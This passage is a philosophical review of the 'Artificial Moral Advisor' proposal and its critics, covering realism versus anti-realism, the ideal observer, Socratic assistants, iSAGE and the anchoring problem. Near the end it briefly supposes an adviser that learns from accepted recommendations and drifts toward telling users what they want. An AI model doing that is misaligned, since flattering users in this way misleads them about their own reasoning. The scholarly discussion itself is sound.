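Giubilini and Savulescu accept that killing or stealing is sometimes permissible, for instance to defend others or to save someone from starvation. They consider such cases very rare, and say that users who know the software doesn't handle them would be no worse off than without it. Later versions might be able to distinguish killing a bomber to save many lives from killing in a terrorist attack. This is a fair reply about self-defence, but it is weaker for abortion and the withdrawal of life support, which are not rare and on which people may badly want advice. The experts would have to decide whether a fetus is a person before they could say whether a ban on advice about killing people covers abortion, and the need to live together doesn't answer that question. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, list the lack of universal consensus among the complications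 such software faces.

Giubilini and Savulescu call ethical relativism "not a defensible position" and describe the relativistic AMA as a practical first step away from it. The AMA would start from the user's own moral code, show her the full consequences of her actions, and suggest other acts or values. Fuller versions could tell her what moral leaders had chosen in similar situations. Ideally, the AMA would be an adviser and "perhaps even persuader".

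Someone can reject relativism and still build an adviser that takes its ends from the user, just as a teacher can start from a pupil's mistaken answer without thinking it correct. But the teacher knows the right answer, and Giubilini and Savulescu don't explain how the AMA would know which values to steer people towards. The example of moral leaders doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to decide who counts as one.

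### The utilitarian who won't pay

The AMA will sometimes surprise its user with advice she finds hard to accept, and this is the paper's best-developed mechanism for improving her principles. Giubilini and Savulescu count it as a strength because it can move her towards reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together. The equilibrium is narrow if she works within one moral outlook, such as utilitarianism or a religion, and wide if she also weighs that outlook against others.

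Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of a user who wants to be altruistic in the utilitarian way, impartially and as effectively as possible. The AMA's advice, such as giving most of her income to charity, often seems to her to go beyond duty. She might convince herself that giving away a substantial part of her income is a duty after all, or she might accept a milder version of the advice and give a third instead of half. Either response would bring her closer to a narrow equilibrium.

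She might instead decide that she doesn't want to hold such a demanding theory, which would start moving her toward a wide equilibrium. She could adopt "easy rescue" utilitarianism, under which people should do the most good only as long as they don't have to sacrifice too much. Or she could add religious elements, or duties that don't depend on consequences. The AMA could store her new criteria for future decisions.

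The advice is still useful, because a person can call herself a utilitarian for years without working out what sacrifices that would require of her. The AMA does the calculation, so she can't abandon it when the answer becomes uncomfortable. She learns that her reluctance to make those sacrifices is inconsistent with her principle and the facts.

The AMA gives the user much less help in deciding which of her conflicting commitments should give way. Giubilini and Savulescu say that most people are incapable of balancing competing fundamental principles, and they cite research suggesting that liberals and conservatives rely on different intuitions that reasoning can hardly influence. The AMA can show her alternatives, but it leaves the balancing to her. She can become equally coherent by giving more or by adopting a less demanding theory. When discussing how users could assess the AMA, Giubilini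 and Savulescu concede that users would judge its advice by the same criteria they had given it.

Each time the user revises her principles to suit her intuitions and the AMA stores the new criteria, its later advice moves closer to what she already thinks, so it surprises her less. The paper doesn't discuss this side effect. If an egoist's principles and intuitions both favour himself, the advice may not surprise him even at the start.

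## How critics judged the reworked observer, 2018 to 2026

Few critics have explicitly challenged the AMA's metaethics. Most ask whether people could use the software well, or whether it would make them better people. According to *Limitations of Computational Morality*, philosophers have yet to connect the idea of moral expertise in machines with metaethical debates about how anyone knows what is right.

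Klincewicz and Frank (2018) come closest in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*. They cite the AMA as one of several proposed moral advisers but don't discuss it separately. They ask what risks engineers take on when they build an adviser on realist or anti-realist assumptions.

### A microscope or a food critic

If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, an adviser could work like a microscope and reveal facts that people can't see unaided. The comparison goes back to Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*. But nobody has a tested method of finding moral facts. Chemists can test a prediction about a molecule by experiment, but moral predictions are much harder to test. If the adviser's answer is that one patient should get a liver transplant ahead of another, and the doctors are shocked, they can't tell whether the answer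 is a discovery or a mistake. As Frank and Klincewicz point out, people can check such an answer only against their other values, principles and judgments. It is then unclear why they should trust the machine more than the conclusions they reach by careful thought.

Klincewicz and Frank argue that if there are no independent moral facts, the adviser is like an automated food critic. The adviser's opinions may be sophisticated, but they are matters of taste, and users can ignore them as diners ignore critics. Its engineers also have to give it some basic values, probably those of their own time and place, so it will mostly tell people what they already believe.

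Klincewicz and Frank conclude that anti-realism carries fewer serious risks, because an anti-realist adviser never presents a false moral claim as a discovery. But anti-realism also removes the reason for building an adviser. They expect people who talk a problem through to reach conclusions with at least as much moral authority as the machine's.

In a footnote, they allow one exception, which is that the adviser could still supply empirical information, such as the likely consequences of an act. This exception is the best defence of the AMA, because supplying such information is most of what it does. The diner who cares about animal welfare already believes that suffering matters, and she needs the AMA for the suppliers' records. The comparison with a food critic also fits the AMA badly, since a critic reports his own taste, while the AMA applies the user's principles. A user who ignores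 its advice is either doubting its facts or setting aside one of her own principles.

Klincewicz and Frank also say that anti-realism leaves little difference between a moral belief and a moral bias. They describe an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 people to one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, participants prefer the gamble to the certainty that 400 people will die. An AMA instructed only to minimise expected deaths would rate the programmes equally under both descriptions, since the gamble's expected death toll is 2/3 × 600 = 400. It could also tell the user that the wording had reversed her choice, because it would need only her own criterion to detect this and no moral facts.

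A larger weakness of the dilemma is that it leaves out theories like Firth's. Firth makes rightness depend on the reactions of a mind, which is anti-realist by Klincewicz and Frank's definition, but on his theory a biased judgment can still be wrong. Klincewicz and Frank acknowledge in their 2016 paper that realism and anti-realism, as they describe them, don't cover every position. An adviser that reported an ideal observer's reactions would deserve attention even if there were no independent moral facts. But it would share the microscope's problem, because nobody could check its reports. The AMA avoids this because it doesn't report how such an observer would react.

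### Firth's traits as a specification for software

The psychologist Liu (2023) makes the most direct attack on the ideal observer as a model for software. In the workshop talk *The Moral Psychology Behind Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu goes through Firth's traits one by one.

Liu objects that omniscience is unattainable, but Firth doesn't require anyone to attain it and the AMA doesn't need it. The charge of circularity is more serious, since people want moral machines to make up for their own poor judgment but have to rely on that judgment to build them. This matters little for the AMA's facts, which users can check, but a lot for its moral filters.

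On consistency, Liu cites Jonathan Harrison's observation that any two acts differ in at least one respect. To demand the same verdict on both, someone must first decide which differences matter. The observer's reactions decide this in Firth's theory, and the user's criteria decide it in the AMA. Liu also objects that rejecting all intuition already ranks some values above others. The talk defines "dispassionate" as incapable of any emotion, which is true of the AMA but not of Firth's observer, so the objection applies only to the AMA. Finally, Liu argues that machines are never politically neutral, because their designers inevitably benefit some people and disadvantage others. The AMA could apply every user's criteria impartially and still offer users a biased set of criteria.

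### Whose values, and when?

An earlier paper by Liu and colleagues criticises the AMA itself, and its central objection is that people have no stable set of values to enter. On the psychological models they cite, people judge acts partly by values they have learned to attach to the acts themselves and partly by the outcomes they expect. The balance shifts with time, incentives and the difficulty of the task, so a person may judge similar cases differently on different days. A user never has a moment free of bias in which to enter her "true" values. Events also change what people value. Someone who watched the video of George Floyd's murder, for example, might have followed advice based on her old criteria before realising they needed updating.

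Giubilini and Savulescu can reply that users may revise their criteria, and that the device is meant to steady people's judgment. Liu and colleagues anticipate the second reply and object that an external device can't change how the brain represents moral situations. But the device doesn't need to do that to steady judgment, just as a written budget can help people spend as they had planned without making a purchase less tempting.

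It is harder to say which of a person's shifting judgments the AMA should hold her to. Brandt's formula selects the judgments she would make if she were normal, impartial and fully informed. The AMA uses the ones she entered, whatever state she was in at the time. The instability that Liu and colleagues describe is a problem for the AMA largely because the AMA doesn't apply Firth's or Brandt's ideal conditions to its user's values.

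Liu and colleagues object that writing the filters means favouring some moral principles over others. One filter might be "avoid racial discrimination", while a user wants to favour minority-owned businesses. Whoever writes the filter must then settle a disputed moral question, whether her preference counts as discrimination. Giubilini and Savulescu consider hard cases for the filters rare, but Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day. The designers could avoid the dispute by limiting the filters to killing and theft, but the AMA would then help users who discriminate.

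Liu and colleagues also raise the ancient "problem of the criterion". To tell good moral advice from bad, a user must already know what good advice is, in which case she hardly needs the adviser. They compare her to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who can't decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he consults a priest whose leanings he knows, he has in effect chosen his answer. This objection is strong against using the AMA to choose ends, but much weaker when the user has a criterion and lacks the facts or the time to apply it, as the diner does.

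The last of these objections concerns autonomy. Kantians hold that doing one's duty requires governing oneself by one's own reason. Giubilini and Savulescu expect the AMA to enhance autonomy, but Liu and colleagues reply that its user would be taking advice from an expert with a "transient and noisy snapshot" of her values, not advising herself. Whether this threatens her autonomy depends on whether the AMA shows how its advice follows from her principles and the facts. If it does, she can check the reasoning and make it her own, but if it shows only a ranking, she has to trust that the advice follows.

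Even a user who can follow the reasoning may accept only the advice she likes. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI's judgment when it fitted their existing political and moral views. If the AMA learned from which recommendations its users accepted, it could gradually start giving them the advice they wanted. Liu and colleagues think a version for doctors is more promising, because medicine already has trained ethicists and a widely used set of principles. But they warn that IBM's Watson, a treatment recommendation system that Giubilini and Savulescu had cited as an encouraging example, used disease-free survival as its only criterion. It therefore couldn't take account of what individual patients valued, and IBM shelved it in 2020.

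### Correcting the judgments themselves

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, also start from medicine, but they keep more of Firth's theory. A transplant surgeon told them about being woken at 3 a.m. with the news that a kidney donor had died. He had a few minutes to choose a recipient and no time to read the patients' charts, and he presumably liked some patients more than others. They propose software that would predict what he would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial.

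The researchers first survey the public and medical staff about which features of patients should and should not influence the choice. In preliminary results, the vast majority excluded race, gender, religion and wealth. Almost everyone included urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success, but people disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants. Participants then see pairs of patients in which some features favour one patient and some favour the other, and they either choose a patient or flip a coin. The researchers use machine learning to build a model from these choices that predicts each person's judgments.

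Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would then correct the model for three kinds of error. To reduce bias, they would hide features such as race and check whether otherwise similar black and white patients still had different chances, since a postcode can reveal race indirectly. To measure the effect of ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and see whether their choices changed. To detect confusion, they would vary the number of features participants consider, for example from three to nine. The idea of asking what people would think if they knew more comes from the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who believed that better-informed citizens would reject the death penalty.

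The AMA corrects its user's facts and leaves her criteria alone, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method also corrects her moral judgments. For a single surgeon, the result is close to Brandt's formula, because the method predicts what he would judge in better conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat an ideal observer's disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong, not as what makes it wrong, so realists and many anti-realists could both use the method. Researchers can test part of it by giving people the missing information and seeing whether they change their minds as predicted.

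The corrections still depend partly on opinion. A feature counts as a bias mainly because most participants say it should not matter. If most participants sincerely thought that a patient's religion was relevant, the model would use it unless the researchers had other reasons to exclude it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also admit that confusion can be hard to tell apart from sensitivity to context, which Liu and colleagues consider a valuable part of moral judgment.

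### Questions instead of recommendations

Other critics think that an adviser should improve its users' reasoning and leave the answers to them. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019), Lara and Deckers object that a user of something like the AMA can do little except accept or reject its recommendations. Their assistant has no values preset by the user or by experts. It keeps asking the user what she means, why she believes it and whether her claims contradict each other. It also supplies facts, points out biases and suggests how to carry out her decisions. It would ask the reluctant utilitarian why she thinks giving away a third of her income is enough, whereas the AMA might tell her to give half.

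The assistant still needs standards for deciding what to question. Lara develops the idea further in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* and lists empirical, conceptual, logical and ethical rigour. The last is difficult because, as *AI Moral Enhancement* observes, a check for ethical plausibility "gestures towards substantive normative content", even if the assistant presents it neutrally. For example, an assistant that challenged cruelty more often than kindness would already be favouring some ends.

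Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, defend the Socratic design by distinguishing two ways of learning from others. A friend can tell you that it is raining, or point to the window so you can see for yourself. Similarly, an "authority machine" gives users answers to defer to, while an "inspiration machine" helps them see the reasons. Landes and colleagues count the AMA as an authority machine even though users supply its values, because after setting it up they may feel that their moral work is done. They give three arguments against deferring on moral questions: people who defer may know that something is wrong without understanding why, they leave others to do the moral thinking that everyone owes the community, and they don't develop virtues of their own, so they would be no better than before if the software stopped working.

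This criticism is fair if the purpose is to improve people's motives, which Landes and colleagues take to be the minimum for moral enhancement. It matters less to an official who has an hour to decide on a quarantine and mainly needs to decide well. They also go too far in saying that advisers of this type don't push people to question their values, since the AMA's advice leads the reluctant utilitarian to do so. By their own account, the difference depends largely on how the user treats the advice. A user can take "Are you sure you want to order steak?" as an instruction, or start thinking after a flat recommendation.

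Experiments have given mixed results on how readily people would defer to an AI adviser. In four studies with 2,604 participants, summarised in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones even when both gave the same advice. Participants trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian. Wolff's doctoral dissertation reports four other studies in which AI and human advice had about the same influence on people's moral decisions. These results are compatible, because people can be influenced by an adviser they say they don't trust.

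### From an ideal observer to a model of the user

Giubilini and Savulescu later changed their own design in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), written with Porsdam Mann and other colleagues. The paper accepts that values change and counts the AMA's reliance on fixed inputs as a weakness. It proposes iSAGE, a language model trained further on a person's writings, conversations, choices and online behaviour. iSAGE would infer the person's values from this record, track how they change, and give reasons and a confidence level for its advice.

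Giubilini and colleagues base the new proposal on theories of authenticity and self-knowledge, and do not use Firth. The phrase "ideal observer" appears only in the reference list, in the title of the earlier paper. Their main example is Alex, who cares about family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting her parents less often. It can suggest video calls, and can also tell her that career has been gaining importance relative to family in her values over the past year.

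iSAGE meets the objection that users can't state their values accurately, but it raises a new problem. The AMA's advice is based on principles the user endorses, while iSAGE's would typically be a prediction of what a person with the user's history would do. If Alex has neglected her parents for a year, her values may have changed or she may be failing to live up to them, and her record alone can't show which. Giubilini and colleagues let her decide whether to change her conduct or her ideals. Firth's observer would react to the neglect itself, regardless of what Alex had come to value.

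Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, uses the term "Anchoring Problem" for the choice between an adviser that holds people to their original values and one that follows every change. Either policy will sometimes be wrong. Lang proposes that the software keep two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she wants to be, and discuss with her whether a change is a lapse or a real change of mind. The second model brings back an ideal, but the ideal is the user's own. The adviser would therefore help a user who wants to be more ruthless become so, unless their discussion changed her mind.

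Lang also gives a new argument for starting from the user's values, which is that people have little reason to choose an adviser with a built-in creed unless they already accept some of it. He therefore doubts that even a Socratic assistant could be neutral, since something has to determine which questions it asks.

Recent work on language models raises the same doubt about advisers that take their ends from the user. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) tested models from most major providers using moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgments by the weight people give to concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. If the diner's AMA ran on one of these models and her criterion didn't settle which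 restaurant was better for animals, the model might have to settle it. Two users with the same criterion could then get different advice because they had chosen different providers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether a model's judgments match human ones. A model could pass such a test on familiar cases and still weigh the diner's options in a way she would reject if she could see it.
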